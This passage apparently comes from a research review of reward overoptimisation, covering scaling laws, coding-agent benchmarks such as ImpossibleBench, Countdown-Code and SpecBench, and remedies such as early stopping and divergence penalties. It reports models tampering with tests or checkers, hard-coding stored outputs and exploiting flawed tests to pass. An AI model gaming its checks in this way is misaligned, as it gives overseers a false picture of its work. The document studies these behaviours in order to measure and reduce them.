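As the number of answers rises from 100 to 10,000, the gold score falls by only 0.19, but regret doubles. Most of the increase comes from better answers in the larger set that a perfect judge would have picked. Gao and colleagues didn't optimise anything against the gold model, so their curves show the drop from the peak but not the regret.

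The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at a distance of $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, which is about 2.7 when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The formula can't be right very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite. In the experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the base policy than best-of-$n$ did for the same change in gold score. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked similar, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods.

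Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. They attribute the eventual fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, though heavy-tailed errors could in principle also cause it.

One prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy chose "A sponge" from ten answers, with a gold score of 0.48. It chose an answer about a tornado from 100, with a gold score of −0.34, and one about a pothole from 30,000, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. A high gold score therefore doesn't guarantee a good answer, and the curves leave out any loss that comes from the gold model's mistakes.

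### Larger reward models and more data

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. With best-of-$n$ sampling, both coefficients, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. With reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same and $\beta$ fell, so a larger proxy could be optimised further before the gold score began to drop.

Making the policy larger had less effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. In several of Pan and colleagues' simulators, by contrast, larger networks did worse on the true reward. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, so their result is weak evidence for a general rule.

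Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than guessing. On the usual measure of prediction error, where guessing scores 0.693, a proxy trained once on 2,000 comparisons scored 0.686. Training on the same comparisons four times lowered the error only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect.

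Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the highest average gold score on 128 new prompts, choosing from up to 8,192 answers to each. With $M$ comparisons, the peak was close to

$$a + b\sqrt{\ln M},$$

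where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. For the smallest proxy, this explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 per cent for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\ln M$ did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent. The pattern persisted when they added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

Adding more data therefore helps only a little. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from $M = 600$ to $M = 300{,}000$, raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

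Aouad and colleagues also derive the square root from a simple model. Suppose the gold scores of all possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers. The best a policy can do is pick the best of those answers, and the highest of $N$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average.

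The derivation doesn't really explain the experiment, though. The test prompts were new, so under the model's assumptions the comparisons would have given no information about their answers, and the gain would have been zero. The proxies did well because they generalised from old answers to new ones. The formula is best treated as a good empirical fit, at least for choosing among or reweighting existing answers. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies on the proxies.

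Direct alignment methods, which train a language model straight from preference data without a separate reward model, also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning curve to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

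Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal prediction error withstand optimisation equally well. However, the more recent *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* finds that, for reward models that write out their verdicts as text, accuracy on familiar data doesn't by itself predict how well a policy will do after training. Reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on fixed test data, but policies trained on them usually ended up worse. Some partly trained reward models also worked better than fully trained ones. Making the reward model larger helped, even when it was already larger than the policy.

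### Passing tests and writing usable code

Programmers write tests to check that a program behaves as it should, and a coding agent can run them thousands of times without human input. This makes tests a convenient reward, but they cover only part of what people want from software.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed the projects' own tests 38 per cent of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be added to the project without changes. Of the four that had passed all the tests, one still had a fault in its core functionality, all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation.

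The reviewers estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, while the original programmers had needed about 1.3 hours for a whole task, so even code that wasn't ready could have saved time. The agent never saw the tests, and METR excluded runs in which it had found the human solution online, so the agent can't have caused the difference by exploiting the tests.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. As a control, they reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them.

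METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 because the maintainers were stricter than the projects had been, or less consistent. On average, the approval rate was 34.9 percentage points lower than the test pass rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points lower after it. These figures imply that about 58 per cent of the patches passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after the adjustment.

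In nearly all the disagreements, the maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests. METR also had them review patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. Some of the patches that only the maintainers rejected didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others just had poor style. METR points out that the models, unlike human programmers, could not revise their work after a review, so the study doesn't show that models are incapable of writing acceptable code.

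According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that flawed tests and contamination, where models have already seen the problems in training, also limit the benchmark's use for measuring the best models.

These gaps measure how much test scores overstate the quality of the code, not how much true performance was lost. Wahi cites a case where an automatic change to a prompt raised the share of explanations that another model approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The change made the explanations use vocabulary that the judging model tended to approve, but the system identified defects with the same precision as before. The approval rate became much less informative, with no loss of true performance by that measure.

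### How often models exploit tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models exploit tests they cannot pass honestly. They altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. A model could therefore pass only by ignoring the instructions, changing the tests or finding some other way around them.

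GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on SWE-bench problems in which the researchers had changed one expected result, and 54 per cent of the time when they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. On shorter programming puzzles with one changed result, it passed only 2.9 per cent of the time. Newer Claude models exploited the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the differences between OpenAI's models were smaller.

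The wording of the instructions had a large effect. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was as high as 92 per cent under loose instructions and fell to 1 per cent when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. With the same prompt, OpenAI's o3 still had a rate of 33 per cent. On the SWE-bench problems with contradictory tests, giving GPT-5 the option to hand a faulty task to a person lowered its rate from 54 to 9 per cent. The option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

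These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where most tests match the instructions and a model can pass them honestly. Zhong and colleagues also can't measure how much exploitation reduces true performance, because no solution to their tasks satisfies both the tests and the instructions.

Models can also learn to exploit tests during training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the program that checks the answer. A model could pass by tampering with either one. The researchers rewarded passing the check, with a small bonus for correct formatting, and separately recorded whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

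Of eight models trained this way, two learned to exploit the check. The other six got better at the puzzle, although they had the same imperfect reward.

The results changed when the researchers first trained the models on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model. They had kept every example that passed the check, a common way to filter such data, so the set included some that passed by tampering, about 1.2 per cent of the total. After further training on the proxy, two previously honest models tampered in 80 to 90 per cent of their attempts at the peak. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters almost never tampered, even after being trained on the examples.

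In a separate experiment with 2,000 examples, Khalifa and colleagues varied the share that contained tampering from 5 to 20 per cent. Three small models began exploiting the check sooner when the share was higher, but even 5 per cent was usually enough. The examples probably made the models tamper occasionally, which training could then reinforce.

### How much true performance is lost

A program can check every answer to the puzzle exactly, so true performance can also be measured. One model with 7 billion parameters ended up passing by tampering in 96.3 per cent of cases when it always gave its most probable output, so it can have solved at most 3.7 per cent of the puzzles. In some models, true performance had stopped improving before exploitation took over, so they may have lost little by it. Others clearly lost performance, because they stopped producing correct solutions that they had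 already learned.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared results on visible and hidden tests for larger programs, using about 2,000 runs. Its 30 tasks range from a small data parser to an entire operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests check combinations of features that the written specification already requires. The agents included OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and a third program running several open models.

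Almost all agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, whichever of three search strategies it used. Weaker models passed nearly as many visible tests as stronger ones but failed more of the hidden tests.

Larger tasks had larger gaps. At the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. (The abstract reports 28 points for the gap in general.) Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some long tasks had small gaps.

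Zhao and colleagues call this difference the reward hacking gap, but deliberate exploits were rare. In a more typical case, an agent built a database whose features worked individually but failed when combined. The database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. An agent honestly trying to meet the whole specification could make the same mistake if the combinations were too hard for it.

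To see whether better tests would help, the researchers added combinations of features to the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 to 9 points for the database, grew by 25 points for a compiler, and barely moved on several tasks. The hidden score is a better guide to true performance than the gap, because a program that fails every test has no gap, and harder visible tests can shrink the gap by lowering the visible score while the hidden score stays the same.

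Unnoticed mistakes can also reduce the value of later work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, taken from the histories of 140 real projects. Each request started from the code the agent had left after the previous one. The agents generally stopped once the tests they had written passed. The researchers checked the work with hidden tests and gave no feedback.

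On average, the agents completed 95 per cent of requests when they tackled them one at a time, but only 51 per cent of chains. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67 per cent of chains, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39 per cent. Much of this drop is arithmetic. With an independent 95 per cent chance of success at each step, an agent would get through 20 steps without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. (The chains can do better than this because an agent may repair an earlier mistake before the end.)

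The stronger evidence comes from giving agents the same request with different starting code. They failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they started from code with an undetected mistake than when they started from the human developers' version. Cuadron and Gupta found that correct code by the agents was almost as good a starting point as the developers' own, so the mistakes, rather than the agents' programming style, caused the extra failures. Relying on an incomplete test therefore led to a real loss, even though the agents weren't trying to exploit anything.

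### Compared with optimising the intended goal

One run in "SpecBench" comes close to showing how well an agent would have done if it had optimised the intended goal from the start, which none of these gaps shows. The agent had to write a compiler, and the search kept whichever program passed the most visible tests. The search returned a program that passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, because the program reproduced stored results and couldn't compile anything else. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones.

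The program chosen by visible score scored 43 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than a program the search had already found. The regret was probably larger, because a search guided by the hidden tests could have improved the genuine compiler further. But Zhao and colleagues picked out this run as a severe case, so it doesn't indicate the average loss.

To measure regret from training, researchers have to train the same model on both the proxy and the true reward, as Wen and colleagues did. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) applies a similar design to programming puzzles. It compares a model trained with a loophole in the tests to one trained without it, and scores both on the same test set. Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle would suit this design because its true reward is exact and easy to compute.

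In a simpler experiment, Cuadron and Gupta left the models unchanged but told agents when a request had failed the hidden tests and let them try one repair. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51 to 59 per cent, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. But the repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a previously passing test failed.

The agents couldn't have supplied this information themselves. When the researchers asked models to judge whether finished code was correct, the models were right only 53 per cent of the time. Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their failures when told only that something was wrong, and between a quarter and a half when the message also named the failing test.

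## Reducing the loss by limiting optimisation or revising the proxy

In most remedies for a misspecified proxy, the designer supplies information about the true reward and recovers some true return. Coding agents, for example, completed more work when someone told them which requests had failed, but that person first had to run the hidden tests. A designer with little information can limit how far the agent optimises the proxy, while one with more can revise the proxy during optimisation.

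### A rule for stopping early

In the geometric account, true return falls once the optimiser's path turns too far away from the true reward. The designer doesn't know the true reward's direction, but may know that it lies within some angle $\theta$ of the proxy's. Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop. At each step from policy $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$, they divide the gain in proxy return by the distance travelled through the polytope, and stop before the first step where

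$$\frac{J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin\theta \, \lVert \tilde{R} \rVert.$$

Here $\lVert \tilde{R} \rVert$ is the size of the proxy after projection onto the flat space that contains the polytope. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

The sine comes from adding two angles. A step at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy gains $\cos\varphi \, \lVert \tilde{R} \rVert$ of proxy return per unit of distance. The true reward may lie up to $\theta$ further away, so the step could lower true return if $\varphi + \theta$ is more than 90 degrees, that is, if $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. Before the stopping point, return therefore doesn't fall under any reward within $\theta$ of the proxy, but the next step would lower it under at least one. If the proxy gain per unit of distance never rises along the path,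 as in steepest ascent, the stopping point also has the best worst-case true return of any point on the path.

When the school trains its tutoring program on pupils' ratings, the proxy is 60 degrees from the true reward and has a size of 2.94, so the threshold is 2.55. Proxy return rises by 2.94 per unit of distance on the first stretch of the path but by only 0.71 on the second, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at the turn. The true return there is 32.9, compared with 20 at the end of the path, but the regret is still 17.1.

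Stopping early out of caution can also lose true return. The better test is only 16 degrees from new skills, and a school that knew this would train to the end and reach 50. If the school knew only that the angle was at most 35 degrees, the rule would stop the program at 40.

Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule to their random problems, and it prevented every fall in true return. But it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Since most of the falls had been small, the rule probably lost more reward than it saved in these problems. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

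The rule also depends on a sound estimate of $\theta$. Overestimating the angle only makes the program stop sooner, but underestimating it can remove the protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from expert judgements. They state their theorem for angles up to 180 degrees, but it can hold only up to 90, because the sine decreases beyond that point. The angle between correct answers and new skills is 124 degrees, and the rule would allow some initial training on correct answers, even though this lowers true return from the start.

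### Staying close to behaviour where the proxy works

It may be easier to estimate how well the proxy works on behaviour that already exists. Laidlaw and colleagues, who define a proxy by its correlation $r > 0$ with the true reward under a base policy $\pi_0$, prove a lower limit on how much a new policy $\pi$ improves on that base policy:

$$\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi) - J_{\tilde{R}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

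The returns here are averages per step, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's. It is calculated by dividing the new policy's visit frequency for each state-action pair by the base policy's, subtracting 1, and averaging the results over the new policy's visits. The divergence is infinite if the new policy visits any state-action pair that the base policy never visits, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

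The bound is positive when the proxy gain exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If $r$ is the cosine of an angle, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is its sine, so this is the stopping rule's test with a different measure of distance. The difference matters because the new measure gives more weight to changes where the base policy seldom goes, and nobody has checked the proxy there.

Suppose teachers at the school lecture in 50 per cent of weeks, practise in 49 per cent and repeat in 1 per cent. The correlation between correct answers and new skills is then 0.58, and the teachers' true return is 34.6. If the program maximises the right-hand side of the bound, it practises 86 per cent of the time and repeats 14 per cent. The bound guarantees a true return of at least 41.4, and the program achieves 44.3. Without the penalty, it would always repeat, for a true return of 10.

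The usual penalty in training language models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows with the logarithm of how much more common an action becomes. An action taken 1,000 times as often counts as 6.9 on that measure and 999 on the chi-squared one. In the school's case, no strength of the Kullback–Leibler penalty gives a true return above 36.0, because repeating becomes too common before lecturing has shrunk much. Heavy-tailed errors make the difference between the two measures larger. The policy that scored above a million once in 100,000 answers has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0003 and a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

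Laidlaw and colleagues also compare policies by their whole occupancy measures (how often they visit each state and take each action there) instead of by their choice of action in each state. In their glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step can act almost identically to the base policy while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that penalties on the choice of action generally can't guarantee an improvement in true return. When a language model answers a single prompt, the two comparisons are the same.

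Nobody can calculate the divergence exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The table gives the median true return over five runs, at whichever penalty strength worked best.

| Simulator | Base policy | Kullback–Leibler, actions | Chi-squared, occupancy | Trained on true reward | Share of available gain, chi-squared |
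|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 | 11% |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 | 124% |

Both penalties prevented the enormous losses that came from training on the proxy alone. The occupancy penalty also recovered most of the available gain in three of the four simulators. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy omits political cost, and staying near the base policy doesn't supply the missing term. Even the best variant recovered only 21 per cent of the available gain there. The choice between penalties made little difference for a language model scored by a larger reward model. The base policy scored 16.37, unpenalised training 9.16, the Kullback–Leibler penalty 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94.

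These results are somewhat optimistic, because picking the best penalty strength requires the true reward. The strength recommended in theory is $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, but the designer still needs to know $r$. However, the chi-squared occupancy penalty did well over a fairly wide range of strengths.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

Liu and colleagues (April 2026) start from the same definition but choose the policy with the highest true return under the worst reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. To find that reward, split any candidate into a part that moves with the proxy and a part uncorrelated with it. The first part contributes $r$ times the proxy gain. The second can be as harmful as the policy's remaining movement allows. If $a$ is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst case is

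$$r a - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - a^2}.$$

This penalty differs from the earlier one in the $-a^2$ term. A policy has to move away from the base policy to raise the proxy at all, and this formula doesn't penalise that part of the movement a second time. It gives the lowest true return that fits the assumptions, so its guarantee is at least as good as the earlier one. At the school, the program would practise 90 per cent of the time and repeat 10 per cent, and the true return and the guarantee would both be 46.0.

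In tests on the same simulators and the language-model task, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method and competitive true returns. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, they also drew 1,000 random rewards at each of several levels of correlation and scored the trained policies on all of them. Their method had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. Part of the improvement came from training the second network for longer. When they did the same for the earlier method, its policies spent much less time in states that the base policy never visits.

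A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The worst-case weights show which features the policy neglects, so the designer can correct the proxy. The variant did best when those features were the correct ones and performed less well when the true reward included others.

The main difficulty is choosing $r$. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for both tomatoes and the language model. This avoids using the true reward, but they acknowledge there is no principled way to choose $r$. A higher $r$ improves the calculated worst case for any policy that raises the proxy, whether or not the proxy is that good.

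Disagreement between models is another possible warning sign. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward when estimates of an action's value disagree or when human raters do. The paper reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking, although the raters were simulated. The method assumes that disagreement rises with the error in the proxy. It wouldn't help in the school example, where the proxy is the number of correct answers, because everyone who counts them gets the same number.

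### An intermediate level of optimisation

Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation can be worthwhile even when the proxy carries very little information. They start from an even mixture of the policies that look best to someone who knows neither the environment nor the true reward, then optimise the proxy with a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from that mixture. For any limit on the proxy's information, however small, some proxy within that limit yields a policy that beats the best uninformed policy on average, if it is optimised to the right degree. This requires only that the policies in the mixture have some chance of differing in true reward.

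As in Wahi's example, true return at first changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy, so even a slightly informative proxy can help. Under the information bound, a fully capable optimiser does worse than an uninformed policy if its proxy carries too few bits. Where both results apply, and all policies look equally good beforehand, some intermediate amount of optimisation gives a higher true return than either none or full optimisation.

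The theorem guarantees only that some proxy works, and a particular designer's proxy may not. With Wahi's proxy B, for example, true reward fell from the first step, so it was best not to optimise it. Even for a proxy that does work, the theorem doesn't give the right level of optimisation, and finding it requires some measurement of true return.

### Changing what the proxy includes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the designer revise the proxy during optimisation. For their remedies, they keep the compactness condition and also assume that the true value $U$ is concave and the constraint $C$ is convex, both with smooth slopes. Roughly, as an attribute rises, each further increase adds no more to $U$ than the last and uses up at least as much of what the constraint allows.

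Their first remedy keeps the proxy unchanged and requires the agent to hold every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level. With those attributes fixed, the proxy scores the rest exactly as $U$ does. By Proposition 2, proxy value then equals true value in every state the agent can reach, so any increase in proxy value also increases true value.

In the recommendation feed, the optimiser would use up the spare attention and stop at a true value of 19.5, only 0.5 below the optimum. If diversity and well-being had started at 1 instead of 6, the same method would end at 16, with a regret of 4, because it prevents new damage but can't repair a bad starting point. The method also requires the agent to avoid affecting a large and possibly unknown set of attributes. Researchers have tried to approximate this by penalising changes to the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect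 that to remain difficult.

The second remedy lets the designer inspect the state at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. Without further assumptions, this does not guarantee any gain. An agent could raise an attribute the proxy mentions at a tiny rate $\varepsilon$ while lowering an unmentioned one at the rate $1/\varepsilon$. The proxy would rise, but true value could collapse before the first inspection. By Proposition 3, switching the agent off immediately gives the best worst-case result, a gain of zero.

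Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which never changes an attribute more than it needs to. Formally, the agent never chooses a state if another feasible state gives at least as much proxy value, keeps every attribute at least as close to its starting level, and keeps at least one attribute closer. Such an agent lowers diversity only when doing so allows more revenue or engagement.

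Theorem 3 shows which attributes to include in the proxy. Suppose the proxy can include $J$ attributes, and the designer picks the $J$ with the highest sensitivity, or true value per unit of resources. If these are strictly more sensitive than the rest, then every efficient change that raises the proxy also raises true value, provided the state is close enough to the starting state. This is because each unit of resources moves from an attribute where it adds less true value to one where it adds more.

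In the feed, the sensitivity of an attribute at level $s$ is $1/(2s)$. Sensitivity is therefore 0.25 for revenue and engagement quality, which are at 2, and 0.083 for the other attributes, which are at 6, so the designers' original proxy is the right one to start with. If the agent takes equally from diversity and well-being, that proxy stays safe until true value peaks at 20, when the designers have to stop. If the agent takes only from diversity, the guarantee ends slightly earlier, at a true value of 19.9, when diversity reaches the same level as revenue and engagement quality.

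Proposition 4 extends this to many rounds. At each inspection, the designer picks the most sensitive attributes again, and true value keeps rising as long as the agent can't leave the safe neighbourhood between inspections. An agent that works twice as fast needs inspections twice as often. The agent must also let the designer switch it off or change the proxy. The guarantee ends when the $J+1$ most sensitive attributes tie, which can happen well short of the optimum.

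The last remedy combines both ideas. In each round, the proxy includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds all the others fixed. Suppose the four attributes of the feed start at 1, 3, 5 and 8, for a total of 17. The first round trades well-being for revenue until both are at 5.74, which raises the total to 19.49. The next two rounds raise it to 19.91 and 19.97. By Proposition 5, this process converges to the true optimum, because it can settle only when all sensitivities are equal and no resources are left. With $U$ concave and $C$ convex, no feasible state is better.

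The proof doesn't cover the case where an attribute is already at its lower bound. If the least sensitive attribute can't fall, the agent can't trade it away, and the process can stall even though moving resources between two other attributes would help. Pairing the most sensitive attribute with the least sensitive one that can still fall would fix this.

### Whether the designer could know enough to revise

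Neth objects that these schemes assume away the reason for using a proxy. Any attribute may become the most or least sensitive, so the designer must be able to measure all of them. Sensitivities are changes in true value, which the designer supposedly couldn't measure either. The agent also has to hold constant attributes that perhaps nobody can observe. His objection that compactness excludes true values with a lower limit applies here too. However, requiring $U$ to be concave would exclude them anyway, because a strictly increasing concave function has no lower limit.

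The objection about measurement is strong, though the last scheme requires somewhat less than knowing the full true value. In each round, the designer only has to weigh two attributes against each other near the current state. People can sometimes make such comparisons even when they couldn't write down a complete objective. But to find the right pair, the designer must first compare all the attributes, including those nobody has thought of.

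Neth prefers a weaker rule, which he calls chill optimisation. The designer builds the best proxy available, optimises it until true value starts to fall, then stops and tries to build a better proxy. The designer needs to know only whether true value is rising or falling.

It also guarantees less. The process may not reach the optimum, and true value may fall from the first step, leaving the designer with a small loss. Stopping for good at the first fall can also be a mistake. In the earlier example with five groups of outputs, a designer who did so would have missed most of the gain.

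Neth acknowledges that even the direction of true value can be hard to judge. The damage may come late, or something unrelated to the agent may cause it. For example, a school might see results fall because of a flu outbreak and abandon a good tutoring program. The agent also has to accept being switched off. He still thinks this problem is easier than constructing the best proxy for every state.

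### Reading the proxy as evidence

A designer who chose a proxy for a reason has already revealed something about the true reward. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses this information. Laidlaw and colleagues list it among the attempts to infer the true reward from the proxy and its context. The method assumes that the designer had a particular environment in mind and tended to pick a proxy that would lead to good behaviour there. In simplified form,

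$$P(R \mid \tilde{R}) \;\propto\; P(\tilde{R} \mid R)\,P(R), \qquad P(\tilde{R} \mid R) \;\propto\; e^{\beta J_R(\tilde{\pi})},$$

where $\tilde{\pi}$ is the policy that the proxy produces in the environment the designer had in mind, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. $P(R)$ is what the agent believed about the true reward beforehand.

Suppose the school considered only lecturing and practising when it wrote its reward. Rewarding correct answers makes the program practise, so the school's choice of reward is good evidence that practising teaches more than lecturing, but no evidence about repeating easy questions. That choice fits a true reward under which repeating teaches 1 skill a week as well as one under which it teaches 11. An agent that took the proxy literally would repeat easy questions because doing so produces 30 correct answers. An agent that used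 inverse reward design would stay as uncertain about repeating as it was at the start.

The agent's next choice depends on its attitude to risk. If repeating is equally likely to teach 1 or 11 skills a week, it teaches 6 on average, against 5 for practising, so an agent that maximises the average would still repeat. An agent that gives extra weight to bad possibilities would practise, and its regret would be zero. However, this caution also makes the agent avoid new options that are good.

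The method shares the main weakness of the school's original reward. It is limited to rewards built from features in its model, and if none of them includes the omitted attribute, inference cannot add it. Hadfield-Menell's simulated robot, which kept overriding good orders, had the same problem.

### Knowledge required and return given up

| Method | What the designer must know | True return it may give up |
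|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | A limit on the angle between proxy and true reward | 10 to 44% on average in random problems |
| Occupancy penalty | A decent base policy and the proxy's correlation under it | From none to 89% of the available gain in four simulators |
| Worst-case reward | The same | Gains that depend on trusting the proxy further |
| Holding the rest fixed | True trade-offs among mentioned attributes, and how to leave the others alone | Anything that requires changing the others |
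| Most sensitive attributes | Sensitivities at every inspection, and that the agent is efficient | Whatever remains when the top attributes tie |
| Most and least sensitive | Sensitivities of all attributes, and how to hold the others fixed | None in the long run |
| Stopping when things get worse | Whether true value is rising | Anything beyond the first peak |
| Inverse reward design | The environment the designer had in mind, and a set of rewards that includes the true one | Good options that the proxy gives no evidence about |

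The first three methods mainly keep the designer from ending up worse off than before, and can leave a large regret. Only the pairing scheme is meant to remove regret altogether, and it needs nearly as much knowledge as writing down the true reward. For most designers, penalising departures from a good base policy is probably the most practical choice, because a base policy often already exists and a proxy is easiest to check on that policy's behaviour.

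Limiting optimisation can also be combined with revising the proxy. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent should keep learning the designer's preferences as it works, including by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. Karwowski and colleagues propose using their stopping test to decide when such questions are worth asking. At the school, training on pupils' ratings would pause once repeating had disappeared, with a true return of 32.9. The only open question would then be whether lecturing or practising teaches more. If the school tested a few pupils' new skills after each and corrected the reward accordingly, the program would come to practise all the time, raising the true return to 50.
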